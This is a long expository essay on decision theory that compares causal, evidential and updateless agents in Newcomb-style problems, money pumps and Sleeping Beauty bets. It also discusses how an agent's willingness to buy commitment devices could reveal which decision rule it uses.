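Suppose a CDT agent gains the ability on Tuesday to rewrite its own decision rule. One predictor examined the agent on Monday and has already filled her box B or left it empty. Another will examine it on Wednesday. Wednesday's predictor will see the rule the agent adopts on Tuesday, so becoming a one-boxer for her is worth $979,000, the same as the contract. Becoming a one-boxer for Monday's predictor would cost $1,000 and wouldn't change what is in her box. The agent therefore rewrites itself to take one box from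 Wednesday's predictor and both boxes from Monday's.

Decision theorists on LessWrong call the result "son-of-CDT". Whether it takes one box or both depends on whether the rewrite can causally affect the forecast, not on when the forecast is made. If a third predictor makes her forecast on Friday by studying a copy of the agent taken on Monday, the rewritten agent takes both of her boxes too.

From Tuesday onwards, the agent won't pay for any one-boxing contract. It already takes one box wherever its rewriting could affect the prediction, and elsewhere a contract would only lose it $1,000. Someone who offered it contracts on Wednesday would see the same refusals as from an updateless agent. Early on Monday, before the first predictor examined it, the agent would have bid up to $979,000 for a contract because it could not yet commit itself.

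An observer can still tell the two agents apart by using an old prediction. The observer offers each agent $1 to sign a contract to take only one box from Monday's predictor. An updateless agent signs, because it was going to take one box anyway. The rewritten CDT agent refuses, because $1 doesn't make up for the $1,000 it would leave behind.

It also matters whether the agent changed its decision rule or only signed a contract. A CDT agent under contract still reasons causally, so it will want to be released once the prediction has been made. A well-designed rewrite of the rule removes that desire too, because if the new agent were willing to pay for its release, a good predictor would foresee the payment and leave box B empty.

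A commenter on the LessWrong essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* expects this sort of rewriting to be common. An agent may foresee that its later self will act against its present wishes, yet not want to commit to a particular act, because the later self will have more computing power and understand the situation better. The commenter argues that such an agent should make itself updateless in general and leave the details for later. Most agents would then descend from agents that had done this or had been built updateless from the start. If that is right, a mature agent's lack of demand for commitment devices is very weak evidence about the decision rule it began with.

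### Is causal decision theory with precommitment enough?

Some people conclude from this that nobody needs a new decision rule. A CDT agent can precommit, or settle a later choice in advance, and it could cover every problem with one commitment: "I will always act as I would have wanted to commit myself to act." It would then pay the driver and hand Omega the $100. On this view, updateless theories are useful for studying which commitments to make, and they needn't imply that an agent in town with nothing to gain is rational to pay. A causal decision theorist can then keep the standard account of rational choice while admitting that it is sometimes best to make oneself irrational.

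Critics reply that a resolution isn't a precommitment. Somebody who resolves tonight to wash the dishes tomorrow must still decide tomorrow whether to do it. Likewise, a CDT agent in front of the two boxes can remember its resolution and treat it as advice from an earlier self whose interests it no longer shares. To commit in the sense CDT requires, it has to remove the later choice, as a driver does in a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. People can do this occasionally, for instance by locking a phone in a safe with a timer, but not for most of the choices they will face.

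Defenders answer that people can keep to their plans. Nobody reconsiders a walk at every step, and people get better at keeping to plans with practice. Even if people find precommitment hard, that is no objection to a theory of ideal agents. This answer works for agents that can bind themselves to a plan by an act of will, but CDT doesn't supply that ability. Meacham's point about willpower applies here, since an agent that consults CDT afresh at each step will abandon the plan when CDT recommends doing so.

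The harder objection is that an agent using CDT to choose its commitments will leave out Monday's predictor, and the result is son-of-CDT. If the commitment also covers Monday's predictor, the agent is following the updateless rule, whatever it calls the rule, and CDT did not recommend that part of the commitment. Defenders can say that this gap hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has studied them closely enough to predict whether they would later make such a commitment. That seems right for ordinary people, and the dispute is then largely about words. But the two rules recommend different acts for an agent whose predictors have old copies of it.

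Either way, the debate affects how to interpret a refusal to buy. If a CDT agent can bind itself without effort or expense, V(free) already includes the benefit of doing so, and the seller has nothing to add. If binding itself takes effort that it would pay $50 to avoid, it will pay a seller at most $50 for the same result. A CDT agent may therefore refuse a contract because it has an easier way to commit, just as a resolute agent would refuse one because it carries out its plans anyway.

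### Starting beliefs

An updateless agent judges its policies by earlier beliefs, and someone or something has to choose which ones. It is unclear, for example, which mathematical truths they should include. *Coherent Care*, another LessWrong essay, counts the need for this choice as a drawback of updatelessness, since an EDT agent needs only its current beliefs and a CDT agent needs only those and some causal information.

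Unusual starting beliefs alone don't give an updateless agent a reason to buy a commitment device. No-mega rewards people for refusing Omega. An updateless agent that started out thinking No-mega was more than about 33% likely refuses to give Omega the $100, and it also refuses a contract that would bind it to pay. Both refusals follow from the same policy. An observer who saw the agent refuse only the contract might wrongly infer that it would have paid Omega without one.

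An agent does have a reason to buy a commitment device if the beliefs it uses to decide on the purchase differ from those it will use when it later acts. Suppose an agent expects to become updateless on Thursday, using whatever it believes on Thursday, and will see Omega's coin land on Wednesday. If the coin lands tails, the agent will already know this when it becomes updateless, so it will refuse to pay. On Tuesday, before Omega makes its prediction, the agent would therefore pay up to $4,950 for a contract that commits it to paying, though by Friday it would pay nothing for one.

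The best policy sometimes uses evidence that arrives after the starting point and sometimes ignores it. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely initially. The agent watches some trial tosses. Omega then tosses the coin, asks for $10 on heads, and gives the agent $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. If Omega holds the trial tosses fixed and considers what the agent would do after seeing them, the best policy is to learn from them and refuse only if heads is more than 10/11 likely. If Omega averages over all the trial tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and pay.

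### Agents with limited computing power

A real agent cannot work out in advance what to do in every situation it might meet. It learns by calculating as well as by observing, and its early beliefs about what it has yet to calculate can be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues therefore doubt that it should do whatever it would have committed itself to at the start. They hope to find starting beliefs that lead it to act as if it had updated whenever that helps, but have not yet found satisfactory ones.

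One compromise is to be updateless about observations and updateful about calculations. Such an agent pays the $100 when Omega tosses a coin. Omega could instead use the parity of the trillionth digit of pi, which the agent hasn't calculated and thinks equally likely to be odd or even. The agent foresees that once it knows the digit, it will stop caring about the other possibility and refuse to pay. Before Omega makes its prediction, a contract to pay is therefore worth $4,950 to the agent, although the same contract for a coin is worth nothing. This assumes there is a fact about what the agent would have done had the digit been different, which some decision theorists deny. A seller who offered both contracts could find out which kinds of information the agent updates on.

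Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning for agents with limited computing power, doubts that any compromise can avoid this demand. Knowing the digit may be useful elsewhere, but an agent that acts on it can no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would have found the opposite parity. The agent also cannot look at everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had seen. Soto thinks that only an agent that makes every decision from its starting beliefs will never want a commitment device, and that such an agent would be dangerous. Two of them playing chicken might each commit to driving straight because each believes the other will swerve.

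Defenders of updatelessness reply that this makes the agent sound afraid of learning. Its policy can include doing a long calculation and acting on the answer, and it will adopt such a policy wherever its starting beliefs favour one. Soto accepts this but points out that those beliefs still determine which facts the agent will respond to, before it knows much about the facts or about other agents. The reply is convincing for an agent with good starting beliefs, but Soto's worry is convincing when those beliefs are poor. Even so, poor starting beliefs needn't lead a fully updateless agent to buy anything, since it would drive into the crash without ever having wanted a contract.

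In practice, a bounded agent has more ordinary reasons to pay for a commitment device. It may expect to miscalculate or to fail to coordinate with itself. If it doesn't yet know which act it will want, it may refuse a contract that binds it to any particular act but still pay a lot for a general change in how it decides.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent may think of a possibility that its starting beliefs left out. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish two ways for it to respond. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan, while an open-minded agent asks what probability it should have assigned to the new possibility at the start and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability. It doesn't otherwise update on what it has observed.

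A game of chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her perfectly illustrates the difference. Alice loses 10 units of utility if they crash, 1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and none if she goes straight and he swerves. At first she thinks he will always respond sensibly to what he predicts, so her best policy is to go straight whatever he does, because he will foresee this and swerve. It occurs to her that he might be crazy and go straight regardless only if she sees him going straight.

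Let p be the probability that Alice, on reflection, should have given to the other driver being crazy. She loses 10p on average if she always goes straight, and 1 if her policy is to swerve when he goes straight. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above 10%. A perfectly sane driver can exploit this by going straight, because he foresees that doing so will make her consider that he might be crazy, and she will give way.

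Whether Alice would pay to be closed-minded depends on when the seller asks her. A device that stopped her from changing her mind would be worth 1 unit by her original beliefs, if she could foresee that she would otherwise swerve. But she hasn't thought of crazy drivers yet, so she expects to go straight and offers nothing. Once she has thought of them, the device looks harmful, because with p at 20% she would lose 2 units on average by always going straight and only 1 by staying open-minded.

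She could still suspect in a general way that new ideas will change her plans. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to close its mind only if open-mindedness took more computation, if it feared that open-mindedness would lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others might treat a closed-minded agent differently. For example, others might be able to simulate a closed-minded agent more easily and so take its commitments more seriously. *Coherent Care* suggests a similar kind of open-mindedness, in which the agent carries its starting beliefs as part of its present state. Those beliefs could then change, and an agent that expected them to change for the worse would again have a reason to pay for a commitment device.

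## Sequential offers that make an agent pay to avoid its own later choice

A CDT agent that pays $900,000 for a one-boxing contract before the prediction gets a good deal, because signing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer built a harsher case in two steps, in which a CDT agent hands over money even though it could have walked away without losing anything.

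### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers a buyer two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. He may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and she can foresee any randomising he might do.

If the buyer buys a box, there is a 25% chance that the seller failed to predict it and the box holds $3. He pays $1 for a box worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so his average loss is $0.25. An EDT agent buys nothing, because buying a box is evidence that the box is empty.

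A CDT agent can't affect yesterday's prediction, so it values each box by how likely it already thinks the box is to be full. Let p1 be its probability that the seller expected it to buy B1, p2 the same for B2, and p0 its probability that she expected it to buy neither. B1 is full with probability p0 + p2, and B2 with probability p0 + p1. Since p0 + p1 + p2 = 1, these add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1. So at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full, and buying it looks worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the agent buys it. Once it has paid, it takes its own purchase into account, concludes that the box is probably empty, and regrets the choice.

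Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can make a profit by putting any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in each box she fills. At 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. If she uses $2.10, a CDT buyer expects to gain at least $0.05 from one of the boxes but loses an average of $0.055 by buying it.

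### The Monday opt-out

The second step turns an average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to show the buyer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers not to show him the boxes if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict his answer to this offer, and he cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. He could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

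A CDT buyer pays the $0.20. On Monday, he forecasts his Tuesday purchase as an outsider would. He expects to buy a box and thinks that whichever one he buys has a 75% chance of being empty. V(free) is therefore −$0.25. Opting out is worth $0 before the fee, so he would pay up to $0.25 for it. Once he has paid, he is $0.20 poorer whatever the boxes contain. The two offers are therefore a money pump, a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent when made, that together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers call it a Dutch book when the offers are bets.

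The buyer pays on Monday to avoid his own choice on Tuesday, although a CDT agent refuses a one-boxing contract once the predictor in Newcomb's problem has finished. The agent refuses that contract because two boxes hold $1,000 more than one whatever the predictor did, which he can see on any day. In the Adversarial Offer, which purchase is best depends on what the seller did, so a purchase's worth depends on how closely it matches her prediction. The buyer takes that match into account on Monday but not on Tuesday, when the purchase becomes his present act.

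Oesterheld and Conitzer think this inconsistency is worse than those in the standard problems, where an agent changes its mind because it has lost influence over the prediction or has seen something new. The buyer loses no influence and learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday. This is a strong reply to anyone who defends CDT's changes of mind as reasonable responses to changed circumstances.

The fee, though, shows only which decision rule the buyer expects to use on Tuesday, as Oesterheld and Conitzer stress. A CDT agent that expected to follow EDT by then would keep its money. They also imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, receives the Monday offer in his place. She pays to keep him away from the boxes. Her payment is evidence of what she expects him to do, but very little evidence of how she would choose between the boxes herself.

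A buyer who thinks he will buy a box on Tuesday with probability q will pay a fee of up to $0.25 × q, so he will pay $0.20 only if he is more than 80% sure that he will buy one.

### Can a causal decision theorist refuse to pay?

Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer uses the probabilities he had before he began to deliberate. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when the agent's beliefs already reflect which option it is leaning toward. On this version, often called deliberational CDT, a buyer who is nearly sure of taking B1 thinks that B1 is probably empty and B2 is probably full, so he switches to B2, but then the same reasoning applies to B2. If he is nearly sure of taking neither, both boxes are probably full and each looks worth at least $1.25. He therefore can't settle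 firmly on any option and stays undecided until something sways him.

If the seller knows he will buy a box but can't predict which one, half the time she puts the $3 in the box he buys. He then gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, more than an EDT agent, who gains nothing, so he has no reason to pay on Monday.

Schwarz concedes that the case is different if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. The buyer then has no stable choice or stable state of indecision. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he can understand someone who says there is no rational advice for this case. A buyer who knows he is inclined to buy a box anyway would be right to pay the $0.20. So whether a deliberational CDT agent pays depends on how well it thinks the seller can predict its choice, and if it refuses, an observer could easily mistake it for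 an EDT or updateless agent.

#### Dithering and coin tosses

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, suggests that the Adversarial Offer may be impossible to set up. He argues from a related puzzle, Newcomb insurance, in which a participant takes one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor was right. A CDT agent choosing a complete strategy finds that each tentative choice makes the other look better. Neal imagines a button that switches between the two choices and a hidden timer that locks in the current one when it runs out. The participant keeps pressing the button, so the final choice is random even though the participant never decided to randomise. Neal therefore argues that forbidding randomisation in such a problem amounts to forbidding CDT, unless the predictor can simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. He leaves open whether the argument extends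 to the Adversarial Offer.

The argument is good for a person, since distraction or discomfort can cut short their deliberation. It is much weaker for a deterministic computer program, which is Oesterheld and Conitzer's own example, because a seller who has the source code can run the program and see where its deliberation ends. Even with people, the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against human players.

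A CDT agent never strictly prefers to choose a box by tossing a coin, even if the seller can't predict the coin and tossing it would earn the agent $0.50 on average. It is willing to toss only if the two boxes look equally good, and even then CDT also allows it to break the tie alphabetically, which leaves it predictable. If the seller always adds a cent to B1, the boxes may never look equally good.

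Some causal decision theorists also require that an agent choose only a ratifiable option, meaning one that still looks best once the agent is sure of choosing it. This requirement favors tossing a fair coin to choose between the boxes, which is ratifiable, over buying B1, buying B2 or buying nothing, which are not. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, tossing is no longer ratifiable either, because a buyer who is sure he will toss would rather buy nothing.

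If the seller punishes a predicted coin toss by emptying both boxes, she may lose the sale, because a buyer who suspects she expects a toss will think the boxes are empty and keep his dollar. She can avoid this by watching him and emptying the boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause the loss, so a CDT agent won't do it and faces the original problem again. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to consider a seller who can detect a toss less realistic than one who can predict a choice. Anyone using the opt-out as a test would need some arrangement like this, because otherwise an agent may refuse to pay only because it has a coin to toss.

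#### Choosing policies causally

Another proposal, policy-CDT, has the agent do on Tuesday what it would have committed itself to on Monday. The agent chooses among four policies: opt out, buy B1, buy B2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything leaves it $0.20 better off than opting out, whatever the seller predicted, so it never pays the fee.

The agent may still lose money. If it chooses its policy on Monday, the seller has already made her prediction, and by the same arithmetic as before, a policy of buying one of the boxes looks worth at least $0.50. The agent therefore declines to pay $0.20 to avoid the later choice, then buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. Schwarz points out that in such problems a plan can maximise causal expected utility only while the agent believes it won't choose that plan. As soon as the agent settles on a plan to buy B1, it has reason to think B1 is empty.

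Oesterheld and Conitzer's main objection to policy-CDT is that an irrelevant earlier choice can change what an agent does in Newcomb's problem. In their example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT means following the policy that the agent would have committed to just before its first decision, then the agent takes one box on Saturday, because a commitment on Thursday could still have affected the scan. Without the peppermint, its first decision would come on Saturday, after the scan, and it would take both boxes.

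A defender could choose a starting date that does not depend on which decisions arise, such as the agent's first day of existence. The rule then looks much more like an updateless one. The wife's case also remains unresolved, because it is unclear whether her decision on Monday should count as part of her husband's policy. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, develops a version that values present and future acts in the same way. It solves a sequential problem that Jack Spencer raised against CDT, but Rothfus shows that it does not solve all such problems.

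An agent can also refuse the fee without planning ahead. It might hold several probability distributions at once, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for that option. This agent buys neither box on Tuesday, so it pays nothing on Monday. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the opt-out can fail to identify an agent that otherwise reasons causally.

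### A $60 fee for changing boxes

Staying undecided doesn't help in Utility Cycle, a case from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*. Three boxes, A, B and C, are arranged in a ring. The predictor puts nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box around the ring, and a bill charging the agent $100 in the remaining one. She is right 80% of the time and equally likely to make either mistake, so whichever box the agent ends up with is worth $0 on average.

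The agent tells an assistant which box it wants. The assistant then offers to swap that box for the next box in the circular order, for a $60 fee, and allows no other change. The agent knows from the start that this offer will come.

Suppose a CDT agent has asked for A. If it is sure it will keep A, A is worth $0 to it and B is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $70. If it is sure it will switch to B, B is worth $0 and A is worth −$70, because A probably holds the bill. B looks $70 better either way, so the agent pays the $60 to switch. The same happens if it starts with B or C. It ends up paying $60 for a box that is worth $0 on average and that it could have had for free by asking for it first. An EDT agent values whichever box it will end up with at $0, so it keeps its $60.

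Schwarz agrees that CDT requires the switch, but he and Gallow disagree about how to excuse it. Gallow, who defends a form of CDT, calls the loss an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons, in which the agent's earlier and later selves each act rationally but together do badly. Schwarz replies that the two selves want the same total, and that no such tragedy can arise between parties who do. He thinks the set-up is unfair to CDT agents, because the predictor foresees the switch and puts the bill in the box that a CDT agent asks for and nothing in the box that an EDT agent asks for. Schwarz's objection to the comparison seems right, but the CDT agent still pays under either excuse.

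Paying the $60 is evidence that the agent reasons causally, but not that it wants to be bound. The agent pays to change its present choice and would not want to be stopped. It would pay to have the exchange ruled out only before the prediction, and then up to $60, because the predictor would take the ban into account. After the prediction, a ban would leave it with a box that probably contains the bill. Timing matters in the same way in Newcomb's problem.

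Gallow's variation on the case looks more like a purchase of commitment. By default, the agent may take A at once, or leave A and choose later between B and C. For $60, it may instead take B at once, or leave B and choose later between A and C. The agent knows that in pairwise choices it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. By default, it would take A now, because it expects that it would otherwise pick C later. If it pays, it would take B now, because it expects that it would otherwise pick A later. It therefore pays $60 to get B instead of A. The payment results from the agent's cyclic preferences, but an observer could easily mistake it for protection against a bad later choice.

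### A sure loss for evidential decision theory

An EDT agent that pays not to see what is in Newcomb's boxes expects to end up richer by doing so, so the payment is not a money pump. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) gives an example in which EDT leads to a certain loss.

It builds on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

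Christopher Hitchcock devised a pair of bets against those who say Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on tails, and at each waking she pays $10 for one that returns $20 on heads. If she accepts every bet, she loses $5 however the coin lands. But the bets guarantee this loss only if she follows CDT. An EDT agent assumes she would make the same choice at the other waking, so she expects the second bet to lose $20 on tails and win only $10 on heads, and she refuses it. Rachael Briggs proved that such bets can't guarantee a loss for a CDT agent who answers 1/3 or an EDT agent who answers 1/2. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 partly by arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem.

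Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty always wakes with the same information. In his version, she wakes on both days. One coin toss determines whether her room on Monday is white or black, and a second determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs $20 and returns $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another that costs $24 and returns $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's colour.

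| Second coin | Sunday bet | Waking bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Gains $22 | Loses $24, once | Loses $2 |
| Opposite | Loses $20 | Gains $9, twice | Loses $2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1 on average, so CDT and EDT agents both accept it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three equally likely sequences of rooms include a white one, and the second coin landed "opposite" in two of them, so both camps in the original dispute should agree that the probability of "opposite" is 2/3. A CDT agent values the return at 2/3 × $33 = $22, less than the price, so she refuses. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one. She expects to gain $18 with probability 2/3 and lose $24 with probability 1/3, an average gain of $4, so she accepts and loses $2 overall.

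Her mistake is a kind of selection bias. When she counts what she does in black rooms, she includes the gain from sequences with both white and black rooms. But she leaves out the loss a black-room bet would make if a black room were followed by a grey one, because the white walls have already ruled out that sequence.

On Sunday, Beauty can foresee that she will accept every waking bet. By her Sunday beliefs, accepting them all has an expected value of 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $24 = −$3, so she would pay up to $3 for a device that made her refuse them. An updateless Beauty would take the Sunday bet, refuse the waking bets and pay nothing for the device.

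An EDT agent could avoid the sure loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable because the two situations are alike in all relevant respects. Similarly, if we see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right. The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks, and the argument doesn't depend on her losing her memory. Conitzer gets the same result with two people who think alike, wake in separate rooms and bet from a joint account, though he admits that a sure loss shared between two people less clearly shows irrationality. He also grants that the argument doesn't apply where an act is evidence about something other than similar choices, such as what a predictor has done, so an evidentialist might adopt a theory limited to those cases.

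### How foresight can block a pump

Oesterheld and Conitzer could have used a simpler design, in which the seller sells a CDT buyer a box and then charges a small fee to take it back. The buyer would pay because he regrets his purchase at once. But a buyer who foresaw this regret might not buy the box in the first place. Charging the fee before offering the boxes solves this problem, because a buyer who foresees his later choice will pay to avoid it.

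Cyclic preferences raise the same issue. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, consider an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with A. An exploiter offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, and finally B for A at a small charge. An agent who considers each trade in isolation accepts all three and pays to get back the A she started with.

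If she knows which trades are coming, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A minus the charge. She likes that less than C, so she would refuse the second trade. She therefore accepts the first trade, which gives her C for A, and stops there. The exploiter earns nothing even though her preferences are still circular, so an agent that escapes a money pump may have done so only because it foresaw the later trades.

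Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then design a pump that works on agents with foresight. The exploiter first offers to make no further offers in return for the small charge. If the agent refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A. She would accept C at the last step, so at the second step she would in effect be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first step she is therefore choosing between B and keeping A at a charge, and she pays. Like the $0.20 on Monday, her payment prevents a later choice that the agent foresees and doesn't want. If her preferences stay circular despite small differences in money, a longer series of offers can make her pay more than $1,000,000 at the first step.

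If an agent is offered a money pump and doesn't pay, the tester should ask what the agent knew. This also matters when the agent does pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* says a pump counts against an agent only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, since anybody can lose money to someone who knows more. An agent may also escape the pump by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit such an agent, but argues that rationality does not require sticking to plans, because it may apply to each act separately.

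Even a genuine sure loss need not come from the decision rule. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) uses a money pump to measure inconsistent forecasts. Suppose a system gives an event a 60% probability but expects to give it 50%, on average, after seeing the next piece of evidence. A bookmaker can buy and sell contracts at the system's own prices and profit from the gap whatever happens. If the gap is D, he can guarantee himself at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the system's wealth, or about 9% in this example. The fault is in how the system updates its beliefs, and it would be there whichever decision rule the system used.

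### An updateless agent that looks exploited

When the coin in counterfactual mugging lands tails, an updateless agent gives Omega $100 and receives nothing. Someone who saw only this would probably conclude that Omega was exploiting the agent. If Omega repeated the game with a hundred fresh tosses, an observer who saw only the tails would see the agent lose about $5,000 and would miss the roughly $500,000 it collected on the heads.

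Under Conitzer's definition, a Dutch book must produce a loss in every outcome. Beauty's bets do this whichever way the coins land, and the Monday fee does it to the buyer whatever is in the boxes. Omega's request is not a Dutch book, because it produces a loss on only one side of the coin. No one could build a money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent that chooses whole policies by its earlier beliefs and can refuse every offer. If accepting the offers left the agent worse off in every outcome, refusing them all would have a higher expected value by those beliefs, so it would refuse.

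The argument for backward reasoning in *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. An updateless agent rejects this principle. After tails, the agent can no longer reach the branch where Omega pays $10,000, so under this principle that branch can't justify giving up the $100.

An agent that bought a contract beforehand can look even more foolish. Suppose a CDT agent pays $4,000 before the toss to bind itself, then pays $100 when the coin lands tails. It is down $4,100, and an observer who overlooked the possibility of heads would count both payments as losses. But given the agent's beliefs when it bought the contract, the contract was worth $4,950, which is $950 more than it cost.

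A tester who can observe the agent only when the coin lands tails could change the reward for heads. If Omega announces beforehand that it will pay nothing on heads, an updateless agent keeps its $100, because paying is no longer the best policy. An agent that still pays is doing so for some other reason.

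## Comparing what an agent plans with what it later does

A traveller who turns down the bank order may be updateless, or she may fail to foresee that she will keep her money. Either way, she sees no reason to buy the order, so her refusal doesn't show which explanation is right. A tester can find out by also recording what she plans and what she later does.

In the desert, the tester asks the traveller what she will do if she reaches town, then offers to sell her the bank order. If she declines, he waits in town to see whether she pays the driver. He should ask about her plan before making the offer, because the offer itself might make a previously confident traveller doubt that she will pay.

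The tester also needs the traveller to reach town. A driver who is right 99% of the time leaves behind 99 of every 100 travellers who would refuse to pay, so the tester would hardly ever see a refusal. If the driver were right 80% of the time, one in five refusers would reach town. Paying would then have an expected value of 0.8 × $999,000 = $799,200, and refusing would have one of 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000, so the bank order would still be worth up to $599,200 to a traveller who expected to refuse.

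### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In 1956, Robert Strotz analysed the problem of an agent whose preferences will change. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) explains the main ways such an agent can respond, using an example from Peter Hammond. A man would most like to try an addictive drug and stop before it harms him. He would rather abstain than become an addict, but once he has started he will want to carry on.

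If he is naive, he doesn't foresee this change. He takes the drug, meaning to stop, and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he would not stop, so he abstains. If he is resolute, he takes the drug and then stops as planned, although by then he prefers to continue. Hammond described the naive and sophisticated responses, and Edward McClennen later added the resolute one.

Skalse and Abate (2024) give a milder numerical example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A woman can buy a gym membership (utility −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (+30). She discounts hyperbolically, so utility t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 she gets from staying at home. Once she has it, exercising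 is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

A naive woman buys the membership and never uses it, a sophisticated one doesn't buy it, and a resolute one buys it and exercises. The sophisticated woman would pay up to 1 unit for a contract that made her exercise, because V(bound) is 1 and V(free) is 0. The other two would pay nothing because both expect to exercise anyway, though only the resolute woman does.

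Skalse and Abate prove that all three types behave identically if they discount exponentially. Under any other form of discounting, an agent's preferences can reverse as time passes.

### Plan, purchase and act in the hitchhiker

The same types exist among travellers who follow CDT or EDT. Under both of these updateful rules, a traveller prefers to keep her money once she is in town.

| Traveller | Forecast of her own act | Buys the bank order? | Act in town without it |
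|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful and sophisticated | Will refuse | Yes | Refuses |
| Updateful and naive | Will pay | No | Refuses |
| Updateful and resolute | Will pay | No | Pays |
| Updateless | Will pay | No | Pays |

A TDT traveller would give the same results as the updateless one, since she also pays in town. In the desert, all of these travellers wish to be people who pay. If the tester asked what they would like to do, a sophisticated traveller would give the same answer as everyone else, so the tester should ask what they expect to do.

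Buying the order identifies the sophisticated traveller, and a mismatch between plan and act identifies the naive one. Someone who recorded only purchases would group the naive traveller with the updateless one, even though the driver will probably leave the naive one to die.

The driver leaves the naive traveller behind only if he can forecast whether she will pay. A driver who could only detect lies would believe her, because she sincerely means to pay. She would get her ride, then refuse to pay, keep her $1,000 and end up richer than anyone else in the table. A tester who wants to see naive travellers refuse to pay could use this kind of driver.

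Stated plans are weak evidence on their own. Hey and Lotito point out that people have no incentive to report a plan honestly unless they must carry it out, and that forcing them to do so makes their answer a commitment. Asking may also prompt someone who had no plan to make one. Hey and Lotito instead have people bid for the chance to face a decision problem, since a bid depends on what the bidder expects to do in it. In the desert case, the tester could ask how much the traveller would pay for the chance to deal with the driver without a bank order. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a naive traveller would bid up to $989,010 and a sophisticated one up to $10,000.

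### A mugging first described after the toss

The resolute and updateless travellers match in every column of the table, but they pay for different reasons. The resolute traveller made a plan in the desert and follows it, although she would now prefer to keep the money. The updateless traveller pays because her rule still ranks paying highest. Telling them apart requires a problem in which an updateless agent follows a policy it never actually planned.

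Counterfactual mugging distinguishes a resolute agent from an updateless one if Omega explains the game only after the coin has landed. If Omega explains it before making its prediction, the resolute agent plans to pay the $100 on tails, because that plan is worth $4,950 in expectation, and it pays when the coin lands tails. The updateless agent also pays. If Omega explains the game only after the coin has landed tails, the resolute agent has no earlier plan to keep, so it acts on its present preferences and refuses. The updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy that was best by its earlier beliefs, which it can work out even if it had never thought about Omega before.

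A payment in the second version is better evidence about whether an agent is updateless than a refusal is. An updateless agent may refuse because it initially thought that No-mega, who rewards people for refusing, was fairly likely. But some agents that pay are not updateless by nature. A CDT agent would pay if it had rewritten its own decision rule before Omega made its prediction, and so would a resolute agent that had resolved to carry out any plan it would have made if it had thought of it in time. That resolution is so broad that the agent is hard to distinguish from an updateless one.

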